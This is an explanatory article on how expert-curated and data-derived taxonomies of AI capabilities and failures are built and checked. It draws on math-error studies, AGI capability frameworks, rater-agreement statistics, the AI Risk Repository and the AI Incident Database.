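# Expert-curated and data-derived taxonomies of AI capabilities and failures

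## What a taxonomy of AI systems sorts, and two ways to build one

A taxonomy of AI capabilities or failures is a set of named, defined categories, often arranged in levels, with rules for placing cases in them. Researchers, companies and regulators use such taxonomies to describe what AI systems can do and how they go wrong. In an expert-curated taxonomy, people choose and define the categories by judgement, drawing on theory, published work or cases they have read. In a data-derived taxonomy, an algorithm or a language model produces the categories from test scores, descriptions of errors or records of what a system did. The choice between them matters because people act on the categories, as a single wrong answer to a school arithmetic problem can illustrate.

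A math word problem asks how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a wire 4 feet long. The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, a Google language model, multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The right answer is 8, since 4 feet is 48 inches. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) classifies the mistake as a "semantic understanding error", which is defensible because the output treats feet and inches as the same unit. But the output also omits the conversion from feet to inches, and the paper has another category for answers with one step missing. An evaluator who looked only at the operation might call it an arithmetic error, because the model multiplied where it should have divided.

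Researchers have tried a different repair for each category of error. Wei and colleagues addressed arithmetic errors by attaching a calculator, a short program that recomputes every equation the model writes. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, addressed missing steps by telling the model to write a plan and then carry it out. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, addressed misread questions by having the model extract the core question, then list the relevant information, and only then solve the problem. A calculator would not correct the answer about Tracy's wire, because 4 × 6 is 24, so an evaluator who files that answer under arithmetic sends the developer to a repair that cannot work.

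In this example the unit, the thing being sorted, is a wrong answer. Elsewhere it may be a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule), a single question, an incident or a whole model. A feature is a recorded property of a unit that may be used to sort it, such as the final number or the written steps. A capability is whatever explains a system's success across a range of related tasks, and a failure mode is a recurring way in which a system departs from the intended result. A single wrong answer about a wire is a failure, whereas repeatedly omitting unit conversions is a failure mode. Taxonomies of capabilities mostly sort benchmarks or questions, while taxonomies of failures mostly sort wrong answers or incidents, so a list of failures is not simply the inverse of a list of capabilities.

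### Six steps, and who decides at each

Every taxonomy takes the same six steps, whether or not its makers write them down.

| Step | Where experts decide | Where an algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Choose units | People pick the answers, incidents or models to sort | Seldom; a program may sample or filter what people collected |
| Choose features | People settle what to look for as they read | A language model may summarise each case, but people choose the input |
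| Group | People group by theory, by an older scheme or by close reading | Factor analysis groups scores that rise and fall together; clustering groups similar cases |
| Name | People write names and definitions | A language model proposes names, or leaves them to people |
| Assign cases | Raters apply the definitions | A language model or other classifier applies them |
| Check | People compare raters and try new cases | A program computes the statistics; people decide what is good enough |

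The choice of units and features limits which categories a taxonomy can have before any case is sorted. *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) adapts a seven-class scheme that Zehetmeier and colleagues made in 2015 for programming students' mistakes. Because its units are all wrong answers, it drops "quality gap" and "lack of innovation", which describe correct answers that could have been better, and keeps the other five classes, including "knowledge gap" and "misconception". Features also limit the categories, because neither an algorithm nor an expert can tell a misreading from a missing step if the record holds only the final number, 24.

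Experts can also group the same errors differently. *AMIR-GRPO* (2026) sorts mathematical errors into eight categories, including "modeling error", "prompt misinterpretation" and "conceptual error", any of which could arguably fit Tracy's case. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses four categories. It puts misinterpreted units under "false premise", missing steps and misapplied operations under "false rule", and plain arithmetic slips in a separate category. An evaluator who switched from one scheme to the other would report a different mix of errors for the same model answers.

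One label can also cover different errors. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) gave several models a problem about buying sixteen glasses, with every second one discounted, for which the correct total is $64. One model ignored the discount and answered $80. Another subtracted the price of the eight discounted glasses from the full price of all sixteen and answered $56. Both errors were labelled a "breakdown in sequential reasoning", which is accurate but of little help to anyone trying to fix either one.

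Most real taxonomies mix the two approaches. *Can LLMs understand Math?* (2025) collected language models' reflections on their wrong answers, clustered them, and arrived at seven labels that run from "complete misunderstanding" to "no solution". A judge model then applied the labels. This counts as data-derived, yet people chose to cluster the models' reflections, and a model's account of its own error may not give the cause. Zhong and colleagues instead took three categories from earlier work and used prompts to assign cases to them. The terms "expert-curated" and "data-derived" therefore properly describe only the grouping step, and it is worth asking who did the other five steps.

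### From concepts to cases, or from cases to concepts

The most explicit procedure for building a taxonomy comes from information systems, the study of how organisations and people use computing. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, begin with a strict definition:

$$T = \{D_i,\ i = 1,\dots,n \mid D_i = \{C_{ij},\ j = 1,\dots,k_i;\ k_i \ge 2\}\}$$

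A taxonomy $T$ has $n$ dimensions $D_i$, each with at least two characteristics $C_{ij}$, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For example, a taxonomy of mobile applications includes the dimensions of timing (synchronous or asynchronous) and communication (informational or interactive). Mobile television is synchronous and informational.

Lists of AI errors often break this definition because they put every error in one dimension, though a single answer can have two faults. Separate dimensions would avoid the disagreement over the answer about Tracy's wire. They would record that the answer doesn't reflect a correct reading and doesn't include every step, but that its arithmetic is right. The answer would then no longer have a single label to count.

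The procedure starts with the taxonomy's purpose, which determines what Nickerson and colleagues call the meta-characteristic, the broad property from which every other characteristic must follow. Someone classifying computers for buyers interested in processing power will record memory and processor speed, while someone classifying them by how people use them will record the interface. Nickerson and colleagues warn that without a meta-characteristic, researchers collect many properties and hope for a pattern. The researcher next sets the conditions for stopping and works in repeated passes, choosing one of two approaches each time.

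On the conceptual-to-empirical route, the researcher works out dimensions and their characteristics without looking at particular objects, then checks whether objects have those characteristics and revises the taxonomy. On the empirical-to-conceptual route, the researcher starts with a sample of objects, looks for characteristics that distinguish them, groups these into dimensions statistically or by hand, and names each dimension. Nickerson and colleagues advise starting from concepts when the researcher knows the domain well but has little data, and from objects when data are plentiful but the researcher understands the domain poorly. They advise a researcher who has neither data nor knowledge of the domain to learn more first. A team with thousands of transcripts and no settled account of why its systems fail would therefore start from the transcripts.

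The two routes do not correspond exactly to expert-curated and data-derived taxonomies. A person who reads two hundred transcripts and sorts them into groups is following the empirical route, but the resulting taxonomy is still expert-curated because the person used judgement to group them.

The passes end when a pass adds, merges or splits nothing, every characteristic has at least one object, and the taxonomy meets five looser standards: concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory. Requiring at least one object is awkward for AI failures because, taken literally, it deletes the category for any failure that nobody has yet observed.

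Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers, published up to 2009 in information systems, computer science and business, that proposed new taxonomies. Fourteen had grouped cases by statistics, 13 had grouped them informally, 19 had reasoned from theory, 24 had relied on their authors' sense of what fitted, and three had used some other approach. Thirty papers did not identify their method, so some of the 24 may have used one without reporting it. The survey predates language models and does not directly address AI evaluation, but it is a reason to look for a taxonomy's method before trusting its categories.

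### What a taxonomy is for

Nickerson and colleagues aim for useful taxonomies and hold that nobody can define a "best" or "correct" one. Their only sufficient test of usefulness is that other people use the taxonomy, which they admit is circular. For AI evaluation that is too weak, since a list can spread because it is short. It helps to ask what the list is useful for, and there are at least five answers:

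- Diagnosis, or finding out why a system failed so that someone can fix it. *AMIR-GRPO* states this aim outright: each of its labels should mark a distinct failure mode and point to a remedy.
- Prediction of how a system will do on tasks that nobody has tested.
- Comparison over time. Wei and colleagues sorted 45 errors of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM into 20 of semantic understanding, 18 with one step missing and 7 others, then checked which of them a version with 540 billion parameters put right. It fixed a substantial share of each kind.
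- Regulation. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act attaches the status of "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", which evaluators are to judge with tools that include benchmarks.
- Communication, so that engineers, managers and the public use the same word for the same thing.

These purposes conflict. Diagnosis works best with fine categories that a team revises as it learns, whereas comparison over time needs stable categories. Regulators need definitions that a company's lawyers cannot easily dispute, while newspaper readers need definitions of only a few words.

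### Agreement between raters

Whatever the purpose, two people who apply the same definitions to the same case should usually reach the same category. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which they agree, and it can mislead badly. Suppose two raters read 100 wrong answers and decide whether each is an arithmetic slip:

| | B: slip | B: something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slip | 1 | 4 | 5 |
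| A: something else | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 92 answers out of 100. But both say "something else" nearly all the time, so they would agree often even if they never read the answers. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Each rater says "slip" 5% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The low figure is fair because both raters saw a slip in only one of the nine answers where at least one of them did.

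If each rater had said "slip" half the time, with the same 92 agreements, kappa would be 0.84. Kappa depends on how common a category is as well as on how careful the raters are, so it is hard to interpret without its table.

### Whether the categories mean what they say

Raters can agree perfectly on a category that corresponds to nothing real. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects the property it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, treats a capability as a construct, which evaluators can't measure directly, as they could height, and must infer from several imperfect indicators. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other (convergent validity). Their scores should also track each other more closely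 than either tracks scores on a geography quiz (discriminant validity). Otherwise, the evidence supports only a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

Rewording problems is another check, since a model that can do the mathematics should still get the answer when the wording changes. Hou and colleagues had a language model rewrite problems from GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems, up to fifteen times each, stopping as soon as the tested model failed. One 8-billion-parameter model, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, fell from 83% to an estimated 32%. Part of that drop came from picking out unlucky runs, because the model answered correctly 54% of the time when the researchers tested it five more times on the rewordings it had failed. Even so, its original score was a poor guide to how well it could do the same mathematics in other words.

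The natural way to check failure categories is to apply a remedy for one and see whether the others change. If "calculation error", "missing step" and "misunderstanding" have different causes, a remedy for one should have little effect on the others. Wang and colleagues tried this on 100 GSM8K problems with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When told only to think step by step, the model got 46 wrong, which they classified as 7 calculation errors, 12 missing steps and 27 misunderstandings. With a prompt to make a plan and calculate carefully, the counts were 5, 7 and 27. The remedy reduced the two types of error it targeted and left misunderstandings unchanged. This is some evidence for the categories, but the difference is only seven answers, and "misunderstanding" also included incoherent reasoning, so it was partly a catch-all.

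Zhong and colleagues then tested a remedy for misunderstanding on a sample of 300 problems with the later GPT-3.5, and errors of all three types fell. Stating the question clearly may help a model with everything that follows, including the arithmetic, or the three labels may never have marked three separate causes. Comparing label counts before and after the remedy is not enough to decide between these explanations.

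## Capability categories taken from theories of human ability

Experts who need a list of capabilities often borrow one from psychology, where researchers have studied differences in human ability for more than a century. They adopt a theory, choose abilities from it, attach tests to each ability, decide what the scores mean, and weight the abilities if they want a single score. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take all of these steps openly, so the effect of each is easy to see. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult.

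### A theory built from people's test scores

They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Carroll contributed a 1993 book, *Human Cognitive Abilities*, that surveyed studies using factor analysis. In these studies, psychologists give many people many tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests rise and fall together. Suppose people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on a general-knowledge quiz, but their scores for mentally rotating shapes track the other two less closely. The psychologists would infer that an unobserved variable, called a factor, underlies the first two tests. Factors can also correlate with one another, and a further round of analysis groups those that do.

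*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises CHC as a hierarchy with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and a single general factor, *g*, at the top. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who combined Carroll's model with that of Cattell and Horn, listed sixteen broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, short-term memory, processing speed and smell.

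These categories were derived from data from people. An expert who applies them to AI produces an expert-curated taxonomy, because no algorithm found them in the behaviour of AI systems. CHC also has critics within psychology, and Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to them.

### Ten domains and their tests

McGrew is one of the paper's authors, but the paper doesn't use his whole list. It leaves out movement and touch, because the aim is to measure a mind and not the quality of its sensors or limbs. It also has two domains for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which McGrew's sixteen treat as one ability. Ten domains remain, each worth 10 points out of 100:

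| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
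| Long-term memory storage | Learning from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Within each domain, points go to narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. The example for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which test-takers must work out the sorting rule when told only whether each answer was right. For long-term storage, one example is asking the system what it discussed with somebody the day before.

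These specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on the questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that two graders could reach different totals for the same model.

The top of the scale is also higher than the definition suggests. A score of 100 requires mastering everything tested, so many people with university degrees would presumably fall short.

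### What the weights do

The total is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i = 1$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of points a system earned in domain $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that domain. Hendrycks and colleagues set every $w_i$ to 0.1 to reward breadth, and say that other choices could be reasonable. Applying some other choices to their published scores gives these totals:

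| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten domains at 10% each | 27 | 57 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning at 20% each; the other six share 20% | 39 | 79 |
| The same four at 5% each; the other six share 80% | 21 | 46 |
| Memory storage and retrieval merged; nine equal domains | 28 | 61 |
| Speed removed; nine equal domains | 27 | 60 |

An evaluator who cares mostly about academic work could call GPT-5 79% of the way to AGI, while one who cares mostly about memory and perception could say 46%. The apparent progress between the two models also falls from 40 points to 25. Depending on the weights, GPT-5's total could be anything from 0 to 100, because it scored zero in one domain and full marks in two others.

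The equal weights are a weak basis for saying how far away AGI is, but no choice of weights would put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 scored at least as high in all ten domains.

Adding the scores also lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, which fits poorly with the paper's comparison of a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores, would give both models zero because neither can store long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a system with a total of 90 but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten scores along with the total.

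### Levels and percentiles

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises governments, has nine AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, which it does not combine into a single total. Five cover thought and communication: language; creativity; problem solving; critical thinking and metacognition (awareness and control of one's own thinking); and knowledge, learning and memory. The other four cover social interaction, vision, object handling and robot intelligence. Each indicator has five levels, and OECD experts wrote a short description of what a system at each level can reliably do. The work took five years. 32 experts wrote the technical chapters, and another 25 reviewed them.

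The OECD indicators are intended for policymakers, and the OECD puts understandability first among its design aims. A minister can grasp "level 3 in vision" faster than a table of benchmark scores. But experts also decide which level a system has reached, so both the categories and the results depend on expert judgement. The OECD describes the indicators as a beta version.

Google DeepMind's framework relies on measurement for that last step. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and the ability to suppress a response. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. The evaluation then has three stages:

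1. Evaluators test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and undergo an independent audit.
2. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks under the same conditions.
3. For each faculty, evaluators work out what percentage of those people the system outperformed.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles with no weights between faculties, although evaluators still have to combine the task results within each faculty. A percentile is also easier to interpret than a share of points, because it gives a comparison with people who took the same test. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking a robust human comparison.

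The framework is so far a plan, and the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. The paper reports large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the framework along with a public contest to build the missing tests.

The two AGI frameworks also differ over tools. DeepMind's evaluators would test the whole system, including any built-in search engine or calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard using search to compensate for a model's tendency to invent facts as a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. A model with good search could do well on recall under DeepMind's framework and badly under the other. DeepMind's approach suits people deciding whether to use a system, while the other is better for developers who want to know what the model itself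 lacks.

### Rating the questions

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) first estimates how much of each ability a question demands, then uses a model's answers to estimate how much of that ability the model has. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in April 2026.

The 2025 preprint has eighteen scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The remaining two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves, both of which make it harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single item are harder to get right than one, but they take no more mathematical skill. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

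Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example questions for every level. In one classic puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the reader must say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing about 290,000 ratings.

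To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on the $r_{WG}$ index, where 0.7 is the usual threshold for good agreement. They then reached a consensus by the Delphi method, a structured procedure for combining expert judgements. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and this consensus averaged 0.86, though the preprint calls this figure $r_{WG}$ in one passage and a rank correlation in another.

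To estimate an ability, Zhou and colleagues fit a curve of this general form to a model's results:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a(d - \theta)}}$$

Here $d$ is the demand of a question, $a$ sets how steeply success falls as demand rises, and $\theta$ is the ability, the demand at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate uses only questions on which no other demand is higher than $d$, so that a failure is less likely to come from another demand. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage to below 40% but leave the ability estimate at 4.3.

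The ratings can also be tested on whether they predict a model's success on questions it has not yet tried, a test the other three frameworks lack. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the nineteen numbers whether the model would answer correctly. They compared it with two classifiers that used the question's text, a fine-tuned language model and a classifier built on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

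| Questions to predict | Nineteen ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks in the training data | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict performance no better than a language model that reads the question. They do better than the language model on new material, which matters more to anyone deciding whether to trust a system with an unfamiliar job. Even so, they lose a good deal of accuracy there, especially for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, which is one such model, the figure fell from 0.85 to 0.71 when whole benchmarks were new, compared with 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o.

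The scales are also useful for checking the choice of tests. The ADeLe Team, which developed them, compared what fourteen benchmarks require with what their makers claimed to measure, and gave nine of them a validity score of 0%. One set of civil-service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also requires several other abilities. An expert who uses such a benchmark to measure "reasoning" gets a score that reflects those other abilities as well.

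### Do human categories fit models?

All four groups drew on research into human abilities, yet they made different choices about what to include:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | OECD | Burnell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three domains of ten | Shares an indicator with knowledge and learning | One faculty | No scale of its own |
| Speed | One domain | No indicator | Measured separately | No scale |
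| Social ability | Spread across domains | One indicator | One combined faculty | One scale |
| Metacognition | No domain | Shares an indicator with critical thinking | One faculty | Three scales, with critical thinking |
| Physical skill | Left out | Two indicators | Movement counts under generation | Left out |

Some of these differences come from the lists' purposes. The OECD, for instance, needs robots in its list because governments care about manual jobs. The disagreement over memory and speed is deeper. Zhou and colleagues argue that working memory and processing speed are informative about people but reveal little about AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give the two a combined 20% of the total.

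The general objection is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in models. CHC groups two tests when people who are good at one tend to be good at the other, and the reasons presumably lie in human brains and schooling, which language models don't have. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that validating a test on people can't settle whether it measures the same property in a machine.

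GPT-5's detailed scores give the objection some support. In auditory processing, it earned all 4 points for recognising speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. In speed, it earned full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and none on the other seven tests. In working memory, it earned full marks for text and none for sound. In speed and working memory, its scores seem to depend more on whether the material is text than on which human ability the test belongs to. But people's abilities are uneven too, and only a comparison across many models could show which abilities vary together.

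*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) provides better evidence because it gave people and models the same tests. It adapted three tests that psychologists use on people and ran them on ten models. One measures spatial working memory. The player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that are already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves, so they had lost points because they had to remember their moves. The models always had the full record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture, although the text added no information.

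A low score on this test therefore means something different for a model than for a person. The person forgot the information, while the model had it and failed to use it, so extra memory would not help the model. The human sample is small, and Haznitrama and colleagues changed the test by supplying the record, which removes the need to remember. This is part of the difficulty of adapting human tests for models, because the changes may remove what the test measured in people.

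How a human test is adapted for AI models can also affect the result. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no credit for adaptation, the ability they illustrate with the card-sorting test. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, and found that the models did best overall on card sorting. The results may differ because of the version of the test or how much reasoning the models could do, but a label such as "adaptation" doesn't show such differences.

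Hendrycks and colleagues defend human categories by pointing out that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. If the question is whether a machine can do what an educated adult can do, the relevant abilities are human ones, however the machine is organised internally. Burnell and colleagues likewise classify systems by what they accomplish, not how. They concede that some human abilities may be irrelevant to AI and that AI may have abilities people lack.

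This reply supports using the categories to compare models with people, but not to predict how models will perform. A psychologist can expect an adult who does well on a few reasoning tests to do well on others because the scores are known to be correlated in adults. Making the same prediction about a model requires evidence that the scores are also correlated in models.

The ADeLe Team gives different reasons for fixing the categories in advance. Factor analysis works on people because the structure of human abilities changes little over time, whereas new AI models replace old ones every few months. Factor analysis also detects only abilities on which the models differ. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and if every model in a sample did the same, factor analysis could not find that ability. An expert who starts from a list of human abilities will at least look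 for it. This is a strong argument for using human categories as a checklist, though it doesn't show that they describe how abilities are organised in models.

Zhou and colleagues have the best evidence on prediction, since their ratings also predicted results on benchmarks left out of training. But this evidence only weakly supports their particular categories, because six of the nineteen dimensions predicted nearly as well as the full set, and part of the predictive power comes from the scales for unusualness and volume, which aren't abilities. The ADeLe Team says the initial choice of taxonomy matters little if someone then builds predictive models and selects the dimensions that work. A stricter test would rate the same questions on rival categories, including some with no basis in human psychology, and compare the predictions on new benchmarks.

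## Failure categories written by experts from literature, incidents and transcripts

Experts who list AI failures usually base their categories on other people's published lists, reports of harm, or transcripts of systems at work, rather than on a theory of the mind. These sources limit what they can learn. A published list contains the harms its authors worry about, whether or not any of them has happened. A news report describes a harm but seldom its technical cause, while a transcript shows the steps a system took but not what happened to anyone afterwards.

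### Combining other people's lists

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected the categories in existing lists of AI risks and sorted them into two new taxonomies. They wanted to clear up confusion over terms such as "privacy", which can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to citizens being free from government surveillance. The team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, keeps adding documents, so published counts differ. The *Repository Update* (2025) listed over 1,600 risks from 65 documents, and the March 2026 version lists 1,725 from 74.

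In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven collections of preprints. They looked for English-language work that mentioned AI, a framework, taxonomy or review, and a risk, harm or hazard. References, citations and experts' suggestions brought the total to 17,288 records. To avoid reading them all, two reviewers used ASReview, a program that learns from reviewers' decisions and moves records that look relevant to the top of the list. They planned to stop once several conditions held, including 50 irrelevant records in a row. But one of four papers they already knew were important had still not appeared, because the program had ranked it several thousand records further down. When they switched to a different model, it appeared within two records. The team screened 7,945 records, left the rest unread and kept 43 documents.

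Of those 43 documents, only 21 came from the database search, while 13 came from references and citations and nine from expert suggestions. By December 2025 the team had added 31 more that other people recommended, so recommendations account for 40 of the 74. Recommendations are a sensible way to find reports that academic databases miss, but they favour lists that the team's contacts already know.

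The team copied out each document's categories and subcategories in the original wording. Many documents name the same risks, so the 1,725 entries are not 1,725 separate dangers. To organise them, Slattery and colleagues used a procedure called best-fit framework synthesis:

1. Choose a published framework that suits the purpose.
2. Sort a sample of the risks into its categories.
3. Collect the risks that do not fit and look for themes among them.
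4. Add or redefine categories to make room for those themes, then sort more risks.
5. Stop when the categories are stable and every relevant risk has a place.

In Nickerson and colleagues' terms, this procedure starts from concepts and then revises them against cases. The team went through it twice because some lists sort risks by cause and others by type of harm.

For causes, they began with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It separates AI that becomes dangerous before deployment from AI that becomes dangerous afterwards. It also separates dangers that arise on purpose, by mistake, from the environment or from the AI itself. After three rounds of changes, the team had three questions with one answer each:

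| Question | Answers, with their share of the risks sorted |
|---|---|
| What causes the risk? | AI 42%, humans 38%, both or unclear 21% |
| Is the outcome intended? | Yes 35%, no 35%, unclear about 30% |
| When does it arise? | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, both or unclear 25% |

For types of harm, they began with a 2022 list by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six areas of risk from language models. Many risks did not fit, especially those concerning unsafe or unreliable systems, attacks on AI systems, and weak governance. The revised taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains:

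| Domain | Number of subdomains | Example of a subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | 2 | False or misleading information |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Overreliance and unsafe use |
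| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Competition between developers |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | Lack of capability or robustness |

The first six domains are Weidinger's six areas with some changes. Slattery and colleagues accept that a starting framework acts as a "lens" on everything that follows. Both of their starting frameworks were also among the documents whose risks they sorted, so some of the risks were bound to fit.

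The level of detail is uneven as a result. Social, economic and environmental harms have six subdomains, but "lack of capability or robustness" is a single one. It would include both PaLM's wrong answer about Tracy's wire and a self-driving car's failure to detect a pedestrian in fog, so an evaluator would learn little from the label about why models fail.

The repository is more useful for finding gaps in other lists. The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, only 7% of documents include risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% include the welfare of AI systems. These figures measure what authors write about, not how often the risks occur, so the 62% in the first table doesn't show that most harm arises after deployment. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. A single reviewer sorted each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary,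 and the team has not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way.

### Inferring causes from news reports

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and failure involving AI systems that are in use. Its reports are mostly the work of journalists, who rarely have access to the system. Aviation has long had compulsory incident reports with findings about causes, but AI had no such requirement when Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, proposed a way for experts to infer the causes instead. ("Open source" here means that the reports are public.)

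The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme consists of three linked taxonomies, which cover what the system was for (such as translation), how it worked, and the technical causes of its failure. Annotators start with the goal, because reports nearly always include it, and use it to work towards the cause.

In one example, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The software's purpose is clearly translation, so the annotator looks up earlier translation incidents in the database, including one in which Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". According to the report on the Facebook incident, the company had recently moved to neural networks. The annotator uses this and specialists' knowledge of translation software to infer the method the software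 used, and then two causes of the failure, "limited training data" and "distributional bias" (a skew in the data that the system learned from).

The report supports those causes only indirectly. It explains that Arabic is hard for machines to translate because it has many dialects, and specialists know that translation software does worse when it has little text to learn from. Limited data is therefore a reasonable guess, but nobody outside Facebook could check whether it caused this mistake.

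Pittaras and McGregor therefore record how sure the annotator is. A "known" label almost certainly applies, and a "potential" label probably does. Annotators attach the passage from the report that supports each label and can add a comment explaining their reasoning. They can also create a new label when no existing one fits.

In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 49% of the labels were known and 51% potential. Those percentages include labels for goals, which are usually obvious, so presumably less than 49% of the cause labels were known. Annotators gave each incident an average of 3.8 causes, so the cause labels far outnumber the incidents.

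In more recent counts on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common known cause is "generalization failure" (poor performance on cases unlike those a system learned from), with 68 incidents. "Limited dataset" is the most common potential cause, with 26, but isn't among the five most common known causes. This is probably because a report can show that a system met an unfamiliar situation, while an outsider can only guess what was in its training data.

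Keeping "known" and "potential" apart is the best feature of the scheme, because anyone using the data can set the guesses aside. But showing annotators how others labelled similar incidents, which is meant to help them, could also spread mistakes. If the first annotators were too quick to blame biased data for bad translations, later ones might do the same. Annotators also have a practical reason to reuse existing labels, since Pittaras and McGregor found that labelling an incident takes three to five minutes when suitable labels exist and 20 to 30 minutes when the annotator has to create them.

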